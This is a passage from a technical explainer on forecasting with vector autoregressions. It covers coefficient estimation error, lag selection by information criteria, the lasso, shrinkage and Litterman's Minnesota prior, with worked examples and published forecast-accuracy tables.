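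The size of the errors depends on how persistent the series is. For a single series with coefficient a and no constant, a small error in a changes the forecast h periods ahead by about h × aʰ⁻¹ times as much. The factor h arises because the forecaster uses the coefficient h times, and the factor aʰ⁻¹ because the influence of the current value fades. Lütkepohl's general formula then reduces to an extra squared error of

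h²a²⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾σ²/T

With a = 0.9 and T = 100, estimating the coefficient adds 1.0% to the expected squared error one period ahead, 3.4% eight periods ahead and 1.4% twenty periods ahead. With a = 0.5, it adds the same 1.0% one period ahead but only 0.2% four periods ahead. The error compounds while the forecast still depends heavily on current conditions. After that, the forecast approaches the series average, and errors in the coefficient on the last value matter less.

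Growth rates often have little persistence, and in the West German example the relative effect of estimating the coefficients falls right away. Estimation adds almost 10% to the variance of the forecast errors one quarter ahead and about 6% two quarters ahead, for all three series.

The total number of coefficients matters more at longer horizons. One quarter ahead, the forecast of inflation uses only the inflation equation. Two quarters ahead, it also uses next quarter's forecasts of all the other series, so it depends on the estimates in every equation. A poorly estimated equation for import prices would then affect forecasts of output and wages, even if their own equations were accurate.

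### Estimates that imply explosive growth

The most damaging errors turn a stable system into an explosive one. A single series with one lag is stable, meaning that the effects of shocks die out, if its coefficient lies between −1 and 1. A VAR has np such numbers, called eigenvalues (42 in Litterman's system), and each is the growth factor for one pattern of movement across the series. If any eigenvalue is larger than 1 in absolute value, the forecasts will eventually grow without limit.

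In an invented system with two series and one lag, each series depends on its own last value with a coefficient of 0.8 and on the other's with a coefficient of 0.1. If both series start one unit above their average, both will be 0.9 units above it in the next period and 0.43 after eight periods. If a forecaster estimates the two effects between the series at 0.3 instead of 0.1, all four coefficients are still below 1, but the forecast gap grows to 1.1 units in the next period and 2.14 after eight, while the actual gap shrinks.

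Doan and colleagues considered this a general weakness of unrestricted VARs. Least squares roughly amounts to assuming beforehand that every value of a coefficient is equally likely, however large. They argued that this assumption in effect puts a high probability on models with very large coefficients, which produce "erratic, poor forecasts" and imply that the series will explode.

Explosive estimates are not the usual result, however. In Lütkepohl's simulation, the average error made the series look less persistent than they were. Doan and colleagues also expected that data from a system that is not exploding would clearly rule out growth factors well above 1. Explosive estimates may therefore exceed 1 only slightly, but even a factor of 1.05 per quarter compounds to 48% growth over eight quarters.

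### The errors of an unrestricted VAR in practice

Litterman reported the errors of the unrestricted seven-series VAR at every horizon up to eight quarters, for forecasts of 1971 to 1975. These are the Theil coefficients at three of the horizons:

| Series | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 8 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 1.89 | 1.23 | 0.98 |
| Inflation | 1.90 | 0.86 | 1.03 |
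| Unemployment | 1.33 | 1.75 | 1.78 |
| Investment | 1.23 | 1.71 | 1.20 |
| Change in inventories | 1.03 | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Interest rate | 1.09 | 1.43 | 1.18 |
| Money supply | 0.86 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The model's errors for unemployment, investment and the interest rate grew faster over the first year than those of a no-change forecast. All three series are persistent, so this is what one would expect if errors in the coefficients were compounding. For output growth, which is much less persistent, the ratio of the model's error to the no-change error fell. The money supply is an exception, because it is also persistent but its ratio hardly changed over the first year. This ratio, the Theil coefficient, depends on the accuracy of the no-change forecast as well as the model's, so the table is only indirect evidence of compounding.

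The one-quarter figures allow a rough check on the theory. Litterman re-estimated the system every quarter, with about 87 usable quarters of data at the start of the test and 105 at the end. With 43 coefficients per equation, the exact formula implies that estimation error should have raised the RMSE by 41% at the start and 31% at the end. That loss is large but too small to explain the result for output growth. Dividing it out of the Theil coefficient of 1.89 leaves at least 1.3. The remainder should be no more than 1, because a forecaster who knew the true coefficients of a correct model should not, on average, do worse than a forecast of no change.

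The formula may greatly understate how much estimation adds to the forecast error for persistent series in short samples. The test period also covered only five years, which included an oil shock and a deep recession, so a few very large errors could account for much of the result. Sims had found signs that the relationships between the series were changing, and such changes could also have contributed.

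## Setting coefficients to zero

Estimating 43 coefficients in each equation made the forecasts from Litterman's unrestricted VAR worse, whatever its other faults. The simplest remedy is to fix some of the coefficients at zero and estimate the rest. Many of these restrictions will be false, because most economic series have at least a slight effect on one another. Sims had already remarked that false restrictions can improve a forecast, and a little algebra shows when they do.

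### When leaving a variable out improves the forecast

Suppose that one regressor x in a VAR equation has a true coefficient β, an average of zero and a variance v, and is uncorrelated with the other regressors. Estimating β adds about σ²/T to the expected squared forecast error, as it does for any coefficient. If the forecaster leaves x out, the forecast misses the term βx, which has an average square of β²v. Leaving x out therefore lowers the expected squared error when

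β²v < σ²/T

The standard error of the estimate of β is √(σ²/(Tv)), so the forecaster should drop a variable if its true coefficient is smaller than this. In *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018) call the ratio of the true coefficient to the standard error the noncentrality, and advise keeping variables for which it exceeds 1. They find that the rule still applies when there are structural breaks, meaning sudden changes in how the data behave, and that keeping an irrelevant variable can make forecasts worse if its average level shifts.

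In an invented example, a regression has 100 quarters of data, a shock variance of 1, and twenty uncorrelated regressors, each with a variance of 1 and a true coefficient of 0.05. Estimating all twenty coefficients adds about 20/100 = 0.20 to the expected squared forecast error. Setting them all to zero adds 20 × 0.05² = 0.05. All twenty zero restrictions are false, but they reduce the expected squared error from about 1.20 to 1.05. A joint test at the 5% level would reject them in fewer than one sample in five.

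The result depends on the effects being small. If the true coefficients were 0.2, leaving the regressors out would add 0.80, four times as much as estimating their coefficients. The result also depends on the length of the sample. With coefficients of 0.05 and a sample of 400 quarters, leaving the regressors out would add as much as estimating their coefficients.

Lags in a VAR are usually correlated, which can help or hurt. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, quotes a general rule from Wu, Harris and McAuley. Leaving out q regressors at once lowers the expected squared error when

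qσ² > β₂′X₂′(I − H₁)X₂β₂

Here X₂ contains the sample values of the omitted regressors and β₂ contains their coefficients. Multiplying by I − H₁ removes whatever the retained regressors could predict, so the right-hand side measures the part of the omitted effects that the retained regressors cannot reproduce. It is small when the omitted lags closely resemble retained ones, as neighbouring lags of unemployment do.

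Omitting variables can do more harm when they are correlated with one another, because their effects can add up. If every pair of the twenty regressors had a correlation of 0.2, leaving them all out would add 0.24 to the expected squared error instead of 0.05, and estimating their coefficients would be slightly better.

### Choosing a common lag length

Nobody knows the true coefficients, so the forecaster has to use the data to choose the zeros. The most common approach is to pick one lag length p for the whole VAR, which sets the coefficients on all longer lags to zero. The forecaster estimates the VAR with several values of p and chooses the one with the lowest score on an information criterion, which combines the fit with a penalty for the number of coefficients. The two best-known are the Akaike criterion (AIC) and the Schwarz or Bayesian criterion (BIC). For a VAR, *VARX-L* gives them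 as

AIC(p) = log|Σ̂(p)| + 2pn²/T

BIC(p) = log|Σ̂(p)| + log(T) × pn²/T

Σ̂(p) is the covariance matrix of the residuals, and its determinant, |Σ̂(p)|, measures the residuals' overall size as a single number. The penalty per coefficient is 2/T in the Akaike criterion and log(T)/T in the Schwarz criterion. With 100 quarters of data, log(T) is 4.6, so the Schwarz penalty is 2.3 times as large.

In a VAR with six series and 100 quarters, one more lag adds 36 coefficients, which raises the Akaike penalty by 0.72 and the Schwarz penalty by 1.66. If the shocks in different equations are uncorrelated, the extra lag has to reduce the residual variance by about 11% in each equation to lower the Akaike score and about 24% to lower the Schwarz score.

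To compare the criteria with the rule for one regressor, we can apply them to a single coefficient in a single equation. The improvement in fit from adding the coefficient depends on its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error. The Akaike criterion favours keeping the coefficient if t² is above about 2, and the Schwarz criterion if t² is above about log(T). Because of sampling error, t² is on average 1 larger than the square of the noncentrality. A variable exactly at the break-even point, with a noncentrality of 1, therefore has an average t² of 2, which is the Akaike threshold. This fits Castle and colleagues' finding that the Akaike criterion is the best choice for forecasting in the cases they examined. The Akaike threshold is also looser than the usual 5% test, which requires t² above 3.8.

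If the data come from a VAR with a finite number of lags, the Schwarz criterion will select the right number in a long enough sample, while the Akaike criterion will sometimes select too many however long the sample is. Ng (2013), in *Variable Selection in Predictive Regressions*, describes an "unavoidable tension between prediction accuracy and consistent model determination."

Both criteria can fail badly in large systems. Nicholson, Wilms and colleagues (2014), in *High Dimensional Forecasting via Interpretable Vector Autoregression*, tested them on 40 quarterly US series, scaled to have a variance of 1. The Akaike criterion always chose three lags, the most that least squares could handle. Its forecasts had an average squared error of 3.78, almost six times the 0.65 from predicting that each series would equal its past average. The Schwarz criterion always chose no lags, so its forecasts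 were those averages.

The formula for the average squared residual, σ²(1 − k/T), helps explain the Akaike result. Going from two lags to three raises the number of coefficients per equation from 81 to 121. Even with all 195 quarters in the dataset, a useless third lag would lower the average squared residual by about 35%, and a fall of about 34% in each equation is enough to offset the criterion's penalty.

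Both criteria also measure fit one period ahead, whatever horizon the forecaster cares about. González-Casasús and Schorfheide (2025), in *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs*, derive a criterion that instead estimates the expected error at the chosen horizon. It allows for the VAR being only an approximation and selects the lag length and degree of shrinkage together.

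### Different lag lengths for different variables

Using the same lag length for every variable is a crude restriction. Inflation may depend on many of its own past values but only on the latest value of the interest rate, so any single length will be too long for one or too short for the other. *Toward More Accurate Macroeconomic Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions* (Webb, 1985) used the Akaike criterion to choose a separate lag length for each variable in each equation.

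Webb's unrestricted VAR had six lags of five US series: the Treasury bill rate, growth in real GNP, inflation, capacity utilisation and growth in the monetary base. It had 155 coefficients, and the selected version had 75. Webb chose the lag lengths using data from 1952 to 1969, then forecast 1970 to 1984, re-estimating the coefficients every quarter. The table adds up the RMSEs for the interest rate, GNP growth and inflation at one, four and eight quarters ahead.

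| Model | Sum of RMSEs |
|---|---|
| Separate autoregressions | 24.33 |
| Five-series VAR, unrestricted | 24.26 |
| Five-series VAR, selected lags | 23.25 |
| Six-series VAR, unrestricted | 25.63 |
| Six-series VAR, selected lags | 22.83 |

Selection reduced the sum by 4% for five series and 11% for six. Adding the sixth series, federal spending as a share of GNP, made the unrestricted forecasts worse but improved the selected ones. Webb described the gains as consistent but "not dramatically large," though the selected five-series model was worse than the unrestricted one at forecasting GNP growth a year ahead. The six-series result also partly reflects hindsight, because Webb tried several candidates for the sixth series and reported learning from their forecasts which kinds did not help.

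One quarter ahead, selection in the five-series model reduced the RMSE by about 7% for inflation and 6% for GNP growth, and not at all for the interest rate. By the exact formula for independent Gaussian regressors, cutting an equation from 31 coefficients to 15 should reduce the RMSE by about 16% with the 71 quarters available at the start of the test, and by about 7% with the 130 available at the end, if the omitted coefficients are zero. The actual gains were at or below the bottom of this range, as one would expect if some of the omitted lags mattered. However, the formula is only a rough guide for persistent series, so the comparison doesn't settle whether they did.

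Choosing separate lengths also creates many combinations to search. Five variables with up to twelve lags each give 12⁵ = 248,832 possible versions of every equation, so Webb searched stepwise. Each search began with four lags of the variable being forecast, and each step added whichever lag lowered the Akaike score most. The score often stopped falling before it reached its lowest value, so Webb continued for several more steps in case it fell again, then tried removing lags from the end. In the GNP equation, the search kept adding variables for very small improvements until Webb imposed a limit of 31 coefficients.

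Other stepwise methods use significance tests. The forecaster can start with the full equation, delete the coefficient with the smallest t-statistic, re-estimate, and repeat until every remaining coefficient is significant. Each of Sims's equations had 24 lag coefficients. If all 24 were really zero, on average about one would pass a 5% test by chance, and about four would pass the looser Akaike threshold.

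### The lasso

The lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) chooses the zeros and estimates the other coefficients in a single step. For one equation, it picks the constant c and the coefficients b₁, b₂, … that minimise

Σₜ (yₜ − c − Σⱼ bⱼxⱼₜ)² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|

The first part of the lasso objective is the sum of squared errors, and the second is a penalty on the absolute sizes of the coefficients, with λ setting its strength. At λ = 0 the result is least squares, and a large enough λ makes every coefficient zero. *Autotune* (2025) describes the standard extension to a VAR, running a separate lasso regression for each equation.

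The penalty produces exact zeros because its slope does not shrink as a coefficient approaches zero. When the regressors are uncorrelated and have an average square of 1, the lasso moves each least-squares estimate towards zero by λ/(2T), or sets it to zero if it is already within that distance. If T is 100 and λ is 20, an estimate of 0.08 becomes 0 and an estimate of 0.30 becomes 0.20. A drawback is that the lasso also shrinks the large coefficients that the forecaster wants to keep.

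Forecasters usually choose λ by comparing the forecasts that different values produce. In *VARX-L*, Nicholson, Matteson and Bien divided their data into three periods. They used the first for the initial estimates, chose the λ that gave the best forecasts in the second, and judged the method on the third. They also put all the series on the same scale, because a single λ penalizes a coefficient of 0.1 equally whatever the units.

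They also adapted the penalty to remove coefficients in groups. One version treats each lag's whole table of coefficients as a group, and its penalty is

λn Σₗ ‖Aₗ‖

where ‖Aₗ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients at lag l. This penalty makes either all the coefficients at a given lag zero or none of them. Another version splits each lag into two groups, one for the effects of each series on itself and one for its effects on the others, so a lag can keep the first group and lose the second.

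They tested these methods on 20 quarterly US series, with four lags of each series and of 20 others they did not forecast. This gave 3,200 coefficients to estimate from at most 195 quarters of data. The test covered the fifteen years to autumn 2007. The table shows average squared forecast errors relative to those from predicting each series' past average.

| Method | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | Coefficients set to zero, 1 quarter ahead |
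|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.81 | 0.97 | 91% |
| Lasso, whole lags | 0.87 | 0.98 | 23% |
| Lasso, own and other effects | 0.78 | 0.96 | 30% |
| Least squares, Schwarz lag length | 0.95 | 1.16 | – |
| Least squares, Akaike lag length | 5.02 | 7.84 | – |
| No change | 1.99 | 1.87 | – |

All three lasso methods beat least squares at both horizons, but a year ahead they were barely more accurate than the simple average. The most accurate method set far fewer coefficients to zero than the ordinary lasso did, so more zeros did not mean better forecasts. It seems to have helped to treat a series' own past differently from the past of other series. A statistical comparison of all the methods tested, which removes the worst until the remaining differences are no longer significant, left only the version in the table that separates own and other effects and a close variant of it.

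Nicholson, Wilms and colleagues added the idea that recent lags matter more than distant ones. Their penalty allows a long lag into an equation only if the shorter lags are also included. On the 40 series where the Akaike and Schwarz criteria had failed, the version that also favours each series' own lags had an average squared error of 0.49 one quarter ahead, compared with 0.51 for the ordinary lasso and 0.65 for the simple average.

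Nicholson and colleagues also tested the methods on artificial data from a 40-series VAR. Every coefficient on all four lags differed from zero, though many were small, so any zero restriction was false. The lasso still had an average squared error of 0.46, compared with 0.61 for least squares with the Schwarz lag length and 1.63 with the Akaike lag length. This agrees with the example of the twenty weak regressors, on a scale closer to real forecasting.

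The lasso also shrinks large coefficients, which recent work has tried to avoid. In *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions*, Cubadda, Margaritella and Prifti (2026) penalise each squared coefficient divided by the square of its previous estimate, and repeat the estimation many times. The penalty on a small coefficient grows with each round until the estimate reaches zero, while large coefficients barely change.

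They used this method to forecast monthly US inflation from about 120 economic series. Their forecasting equation is similar to a VAR equation but simpler, with four lags of inflation and only the latest value of each other series. For 1990 to 2019, the new method's RMSE one month ahead was 14% below that of an autoregression with one lag. The lasso's was 6% below, and those of three other penalties were 7% to 9% below. Some of these gains may come from the extra lags of inflation, which the benchmark lacked, but that would not explain the differences between the penalties. At three, six and twelve months the methods were almost identical, and at twelve months none of them beat the benchmark. From 2022 to 2025, the new method was about as accurate as the others at every horizon.

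The statistical theory behind the lasso assumes that most coefficients are zero or nearly so, as Chen and Wang (2026) note in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*. Economists disagree about whether economic data fit this assumption. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) finds no strong evidence that setting coefficients to zero helps, so it uses a penalty that doesn't do this.

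### Why the choice of zeros is unstable

The rule for dropping a variable depends on its true coefficient, but the forecaster has only an estimate, so the choice of which coefficients to set to zero is also subject to sampling error. We can measure the effect on forecasts in the earlier example of twenty uncorrelated regressors and 100 quarters of data, where each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The table shows how much each strategy adds to the expected squared forecast error for three sets of true coefficients. A cutoff of 1.41 for the t-statistic corresponds to the Akaike criterion, and 2.15 to the Schwarz criterion.

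| Strategy | All twenty are 0.05 | One is 0.5, the rest are 0 | All twenty are 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate all | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Omit all | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Keep if t is beyond ±1.41 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Keep if t is beyond ±2.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

Selection works best when there is one large effect among many zeros, because the large effect is easy to find. Even then, a forecaster who knew which coefficient to keep would add only 0.01. When all the effects are small, the looser cutoff keeps about four of the twenty on average. An estimate must be at least 0.14 from zero to pass, nearly three times the true value, so the estimates that pass tend to be those with the largest errors. When all the effects are moderate, both cutoffs discard many coefficients that the forecast needs, and estimating all of them is better.

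Correlation between lags makes the choice even less stable. Suppose a series depends on x₁ with a coefficient of 0.3, and x₂ has no effect but has a correlation of 0.95 with x₁. With 100 quarters and a shock variance of 1, a forecaster who keeps whichever of the two fits better will choose x₂ about a third of the time. A few more quarters of data can easily reverse the choice.

This makes the selected model a poor guide to how the economy works. When Nicholson and colleagues applied their penalty to the full sample, the equation for output growth left out past output growth but included several components of output. They caution that a zero means only that a variable adds nothing useful to the others in the equation, and that forcing some of the selected coefficients to zero could lead the method to select a different set. Cubadda and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true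 zeros, and every method they tried had difficulty recovering the exact pattern.

As with least squares, the forecast itself is affected much less as long as the regressors keep moving together. Using x₂ in place of x₁ then raises the expected squared error by only about 0.01. During the pandemic, however, many economic series broke with their usual patterns. In 2020 and 2021, the method of Cubadda and colleagues had an RMSE 21% above the benchmark's at six months, while the lasso's was 3% below. Two years contain only 24 monthly forecasts, so a few extreme months could account for the difference.

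## Shrinking coefficients toward a random walk

Variable selection is unstable because it either keeps or drops each variable. When a few more quarters of data move a t-statistic across the cutoff, the coefficient jumps between zero and its least-squares estimate. With shrinkage, the forecaster keeps all the variables and pulls each estimate part of the way toward a chosen value, going further when the data contain little information about that coefficient.

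### Why a partial restriction can beat keeping or dropping a variable

Suppose that a regressor has a true coefficient β and an average square of 1, and is uncorrelated with the other regressors. The forecaster multiplies its least-squares estimate by a factor s. Compared with knowing β, this adds to the expected squared forecast error

s²σ²/T + (1 − s)²β²

The first term is estimation error, which falls as s falls. The second is the part of the true effect that the forecast now misses. Setting s = 1 keeps the variable as least squares estimates it, and setting s = 0 drops it. The sum is smallest at

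s = β²/(β² + σ²/T)

where it equals sσ²/T, which is less than the cost of estimating the coefficient freely. It also equals (1 − s)β², which is less than the cost of dropping the variable. Unless β is exactly zero, some degree of shrinkage therefore beats both.

For the earlier example of twenty regressors with coefficients of 0.05 and 100 quarters of data, the best factor is 0.2. It reduces the added squared error to 0.04, compared with 0.05 from dropping all twenty and 0.20 from estimating them freely. The forecaster doesn't need to find the best factor exactly, since any factor between 0 and 0.4 beats dropping them. If the coefficients were 0.2 instead, the best factor would be 0.8 and the added error 0.16, compared with 0.80 from dropping the regressors and 0.20 from estimating them freely.

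Shrinking every coefficient by the same factor works less well when the coefficients differ greatly in size. If one coefficient is 0.5 and the other nineteen are zero, the best common factor adds 0.11 to the mean squared forecast error, while selection with the Schwarz cutoff adds 0.05.

The best factor depends on β, which nobody knows. A Bayesian forecaster instead describes the plausible values of β with a prior distribution. If this is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the average value of β after taking account of the data (the posterior mean) is the least-squares estimate multiplied by

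τ²/(τ² + σ²/T)

This is the same formula with τ² in place of β², so the forecaster needs only a rough idea of how large such coefficients tend to be. With τ = 0.05, the factor is 0.2 for 100 quarters of data, 0.5 for 400 and 0.96 for 10,000. The shrinkage weakens as data accumulate, whereas a coefficient fixed at zero stays at zero however strong the evidence against it.

Litterman argued that keeping a variable with no prior and dropping it are both extreme choices. Keeping it this way amounts to knowing nothing about its coefficient (an infinite τ), and dropping it amounts to knowing that the coefficient is zero (τ = 0). Economists are rarely in either position. He made the same point about lag lengths, since someone who stops at four lags acts as if they knew nothing about the fourth lag's coefficient but were certain that the fifth's was zero. It would be more realistic to include as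 many lags as the computer can handle and treat the longer ones as increasingly likely to have coefficients near zero.

### Litterman's simulation

Litterman tested the argument on artificial data in which a variable y depended on six others. He drew each coefficient from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 for the first variable, 1/2 for the second, and so on down to 1/6 for the sixth. The analyst knew this ordering but not the coefficients. Least squares could include the first variable alone, the first two, and so on up to all six, or a stepwise procedure could choose the smallest number of variables it could not reject at the 5% level.

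The table shows the sum of the squared errors in the six coefficients, averaged over 3,000 trials. Any variable left out has an estimate of zero. Because the regressors are independent and have a variance of 1, each figure is also the amount added to the expected squared forecast error. R² is the share of the variation in y that the six variables explain. In the "wrong prior" row, the prior variances are off by a factor of four.

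| Method | 13 observations, R² = 0.27 | 31 observations, R² = 0.27 | 13 observations, R² = 0.60 | 13 observations, R² = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, one variable | 0.902 | 0.656 | 0.629 | 0.546 |
| Least squares, two variables | 1.092 | 0.555 | 0.483 | 0.296 |
| Least squares, six variables | 4.227 | 1.023 | 1.059 | 0.042 |
| Least squares, stepwise choice | 1.873 | 0.693 | 0.657 | 0.055 |
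| Right prior, six variables | 0.615 | 0.379 | 0.311 | 0.034 |
| Wrong prior, six variables | 0.809 | 0.518 | 0.421 | 0.047 |

The shock variance in the first column is 4. For least squares with six variables, the exact formula for independent Gaussian regressors therefore gives an added error of 4 × 6/(13 − 6 − 1) = 4.0, close to the 4.227 that Litterman found. Dropping five of the six variables removes almost four-fifths of this error, so the usual advice to keep models small is sound for least squares. The right prior keeps all six variables and reduces the error by a further third. Even the wrong prior does better than any of the least-squares methods in the first three columns.

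In the last column, least squares with six variables is already precise, so the wrong prior has little estimation error to remove and does slightly worse (0.047 against 0.042). A VAR equation for a persistent series partly resembles both situations. The series' own last value usually explains most of its movement, so the data determine the coefficient on that value fairly well, but they contain much less information about the dozens of other coefficients.

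Litterman acknowledged that the experiment gives the Bayesian method an unrealistic advantage, because the coefficients are drawn from the prior distribution. The wrong prior is a fairer test but still a mild one, because it has the right centre and the right ordering of the variables, and a forecaster could be mistaken about those too.

### Building the Minnesota prior

A VAR with seven series and six lags has 294 lag coefficients, too many for a forecaster to consider one by one. In *Techniques of Forecasting Using Vector Autoregressions*, Litterman (1979) set out the Minnesota prior, which covers them all with a few general rules.

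**The centre.** The prior mean is 1 for the coefficient on a series' own last value and 0 for every other lag coefficient. The constant has a flat prior, so the data alone determine it. If the prior were infinitely tight, each equation would become

yᵢ(t) = cᵢ + yᵢ(t−1) + eᵢ(t)

This is a random walk with drift, in which the series changes each quarter by a constant amount plus an unpredictable shock. Litterman considered it a reasonable approximation of the behavior of many economic series.

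The prior standard deviation of the coefficient on a series' own first lag is λ, the overall tightness. For lag l it is λ/l, so the estimates for distant lags stay closer to zero unless the evidence for them is strong.

Litterman assumed that a series' own past accounts for most of its movement. He therefore multiplied the standard deviations for lags of other series by a factor θ, which he set at 0.2.

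A coefficient's size depends on the units. The coefficient on GNP in an equation for an interest rate is a billion times larger if GNP is in billions of dollars than if it is in dollars. Litterman therefore multiplied the prior standard deviation by σᵢ/σⱼ, where σᵢ and σⱼ are the typical sizes of the unexpected movements in series i and j. He estimated them from the residuals of autoregressions that predict each series from its own last six values. Ridge regression, an older shrinkage method, usually scales by the overall variation of each regressor. Litterman suspected that the response of one economic series to another depends more on the size of their unexpected movements.

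Together, these rules give the prior standard deviation of the coefficient on lag l of series j in the equation for series i:

λ/l if j = i

θλσᵢ/(lσⱼ) if j ≠ i

With λ = 0.2 and θ = 0.2, and two series whose unexpected movements are equally large, the standard deviations are:

| Lag | Own lags | Lags of the other series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 0.013 |
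| 4 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.033 | 0.007 |

About 95% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of its mean. The coefficient on a series' own last value is therefore likely to be between 0.6 and 1.4, and the coefficient on the other series' last value between −0.08 and 0.08.

The scaling can change these ranges a great deal. If the typical surprise is 0.5 percentage points for an interest rate and 4 points for output growth, the standard deviation for the first lag of output growth in the interest rate equation is 0.04 × 0.5/4 = 0.005. For the first lag of the interest rate in the output growth equation, it is 0.04 × 4/0.5 = 0.32.

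### Combining the prior with the data

Let m be the column of prior means for one equation, and let V be a table with the prior variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The posterior mean is

b = (X′X + σ²V⁻¹)⁻¹(X′y + σ²V⁻¹m)

The constant has a flat prior, so its entry in V⁻¹ is zero. If every entry were zero, the formula would reduce to least squares. With the added term, the estimates exist even when there are more coefficients than observations, a case in which least squares has no unique solution.

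Karlsson's (2012) handbook chapter, also called *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, shows that adding one artificial observation for each lag coefficient and then running least squares gives the same result. This makes the strength of the prior easier to see. Suppose the shock variance is 1, the regressors have an average square of 1, and both settings are 0.2. The prior on the first own lag then has the same weight as 1/0.2² = 25 quarters of data, and the prior on the first lag of another series has the weight of 625 quarters. With 100 quarters of actual data and uncorrelated regressors, a least-squares estimate of 0.30 for the coefficient on the other series would shrink to 0.04.

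The prior shrinks coefficients less for persistent series, because their levels vary much more than their shocks do. If the regressor's average square were 10 instead of 1, the same estimate of 0.30 would shrink only to about 0.18.

Litterman also made two simplifications. For the shock variance σ² in the formula, he used the residual variance from each series' own autoregression, because the residuals of a large unrestricted VAR are unreliable when few degrees of freedom remain. He also estimated each equation separately. Without a prior, this loses no precision, since every equation has the same regressors. But the Minnesota prior differs from equation to equation, so a joint estimate would be more precise when the shocks are correlated. Joint estimation of Litterman's system would have required inverting a 301 × 301 matrix.

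Karlsson and K. Rao Kadiyala later compared priors that drop these simplifications. According to Karlsson, no prior was clearly the best, although those that allow correlation between equations tended to forecast better. Least squares was among the most accurate methods for a two-series model of Swedish industrial production and unemployment, but the Minnesota prior and two variants of it were the most accurate for Litterman's seven series. One would expect this if shrinkage matters mainly when there are many coefficients.

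Forecasters still use the prior in much the same form. Estima's manual gives 0.2 as the default tightness and 0.5 as a common weight on other series, but warns that this combination tends to be too loose with six or more equations. *MACROCAST* (2026) uses 0.10 and 0.50, tightened to 0.05 and 0.30 for about 126 series. The prior's centre has become more flexible. *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models* (2026) lets the prior mean of the first own lag differ between series, so a forecaster can use 1 for a persistent series and a lower value for one that soon returns to its average.

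### Restricting the sums of the coefficients

The Minnesota prior treats the coefficients as independent, so with λ = 0.2, the sum of a series' six own-lag coefficients has a prior standard deviation of 0.24. If a series has stood at the same level for six quarters, its own lags could easily imply a forecast, before adding the constant, that is 24% above or below that level, which few economists would consider plausible.

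Doan and colleagues therefore added a prior that, in each equation, the coefficients on the series' own lags sum to about 1 and those on the lags of each other series sum to about 0. The forecaster can impose this prior with one more artificial observation per series, in which all the lags of that series equal 1 and all other regressors equal 0. The value to be predicted is 1 in that series' own equation and 0 in the others. Individual coefficients can still be large if others offset them.

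In their tests, imposing this restriction tightly made the forecasts worse. They preferred a very loose setting, which gave the sums a standard deviation of 1.

Sims (1993), in *A Nine-Variable Probabilistic Macroeconomic Forecasting Model*, later explained that a tight restriction pushes the model toward one in which only changes in the series matter, and so removes any long-run relationship between their levels. Sims replaced the restriction with a single artificial observation in each equation, which sets all the series to their values at the start of the sample and predicts almost no change. This still favours no-change forecasts but allows long-run relationships.

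### Ten monthly series

Doan and colleagues compared their ten-series VAR with separate autoregressions, each with six lags of a single series. They forecast every month from 1951 to 1980, using only earlier data to estimate the coefficients. On average, the VAR's errors were about 2% smaller one month ahead and about 12% smaller twelve months ahead.

The average combines very different results for the individual series. Twelve months ahead, the VAR reduced the typical error by 22% for the GNP deflator, 11% for the Treasury bill rate and 8% for real GNP. For the money supply and stock prices, its errors were 1% to 2% larger.

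They acknowledged that a gain of a few percent might look like a poor return on about $3,000 of Cray-1 supercomputer time. But they argued that most movements in economic data are unpredictable noise, so a 2% reduction in total error must mean a much larger proportional increase in the part the model predicts. They also believed that nobody had documented a consistent gain from a formal multivariate method in a system of this size before.

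They chose the prior's eight settings by looking at forecasts for the same three decades. That favours the VAR, but probably not by much. Changing the overall tightness by a factor of ten or more made little difference, and every setting they tried gave results closer to those of the final version than to those of the separate autoregressions.

They also let the coefficients drift over time, but fixed coefficients gave nearly all of the gain over the autoregressions. Estimating a fixed-coefficient version from only the latest ten years of data made the one-month forecasts worse but improved the longer ones.

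### Seven quarterly series, 1971 to 1975

The comparison with separate autoregressions tests whether the other series help. Measuring how much the prior itself helps requires comparing the same VAR with and without it. Litterman did this for his seven-series system, forecasting one to eight quarters ahead with several values of λ and with θ fixed at 0.2. The table shows Theil coefficients averaged over the eight horizons.

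| Series | No prior | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Inflation | 1.14 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Unemployment | 1.62 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Investment | 1.39 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| Change in inventories | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Interest rate | 1.36 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Money supply | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Without the prior, the VAR did worse than a no-change forecast for five of the seven series. With λ = 0.2, it did worse only for investment. Even the loosest prior produced most of the improvement, and tightening it from λ = 0.5 to 0.1 changed the results fairly little. At λ = 0.5, the lags of other series already have scaled standard deviations of 0.1 or less.

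The figure of 0.26 for the money supply is less impressive than it looks. Litterman used the level of the money supply, which grows steadily, so a no-change forecast misses the trend every time. A random walk with drift would also have beaten the no-change forecast.

For output growth one quarter ahead, the Theil coefficient fell from 1.89 to 0.77. This gain is much larger than the formula for independent regressors can explain, so either the formula is very inaccurate for this system or the prior also helped in some other way.

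The VAR with the prior also beat separate autoregressions almost everywhere, a result Litterman considered more interesting. However, he had found the best λ from forecasts for the same five years, so nobody could have known its value in 1971.

### The follow-up, 1976 to 1979

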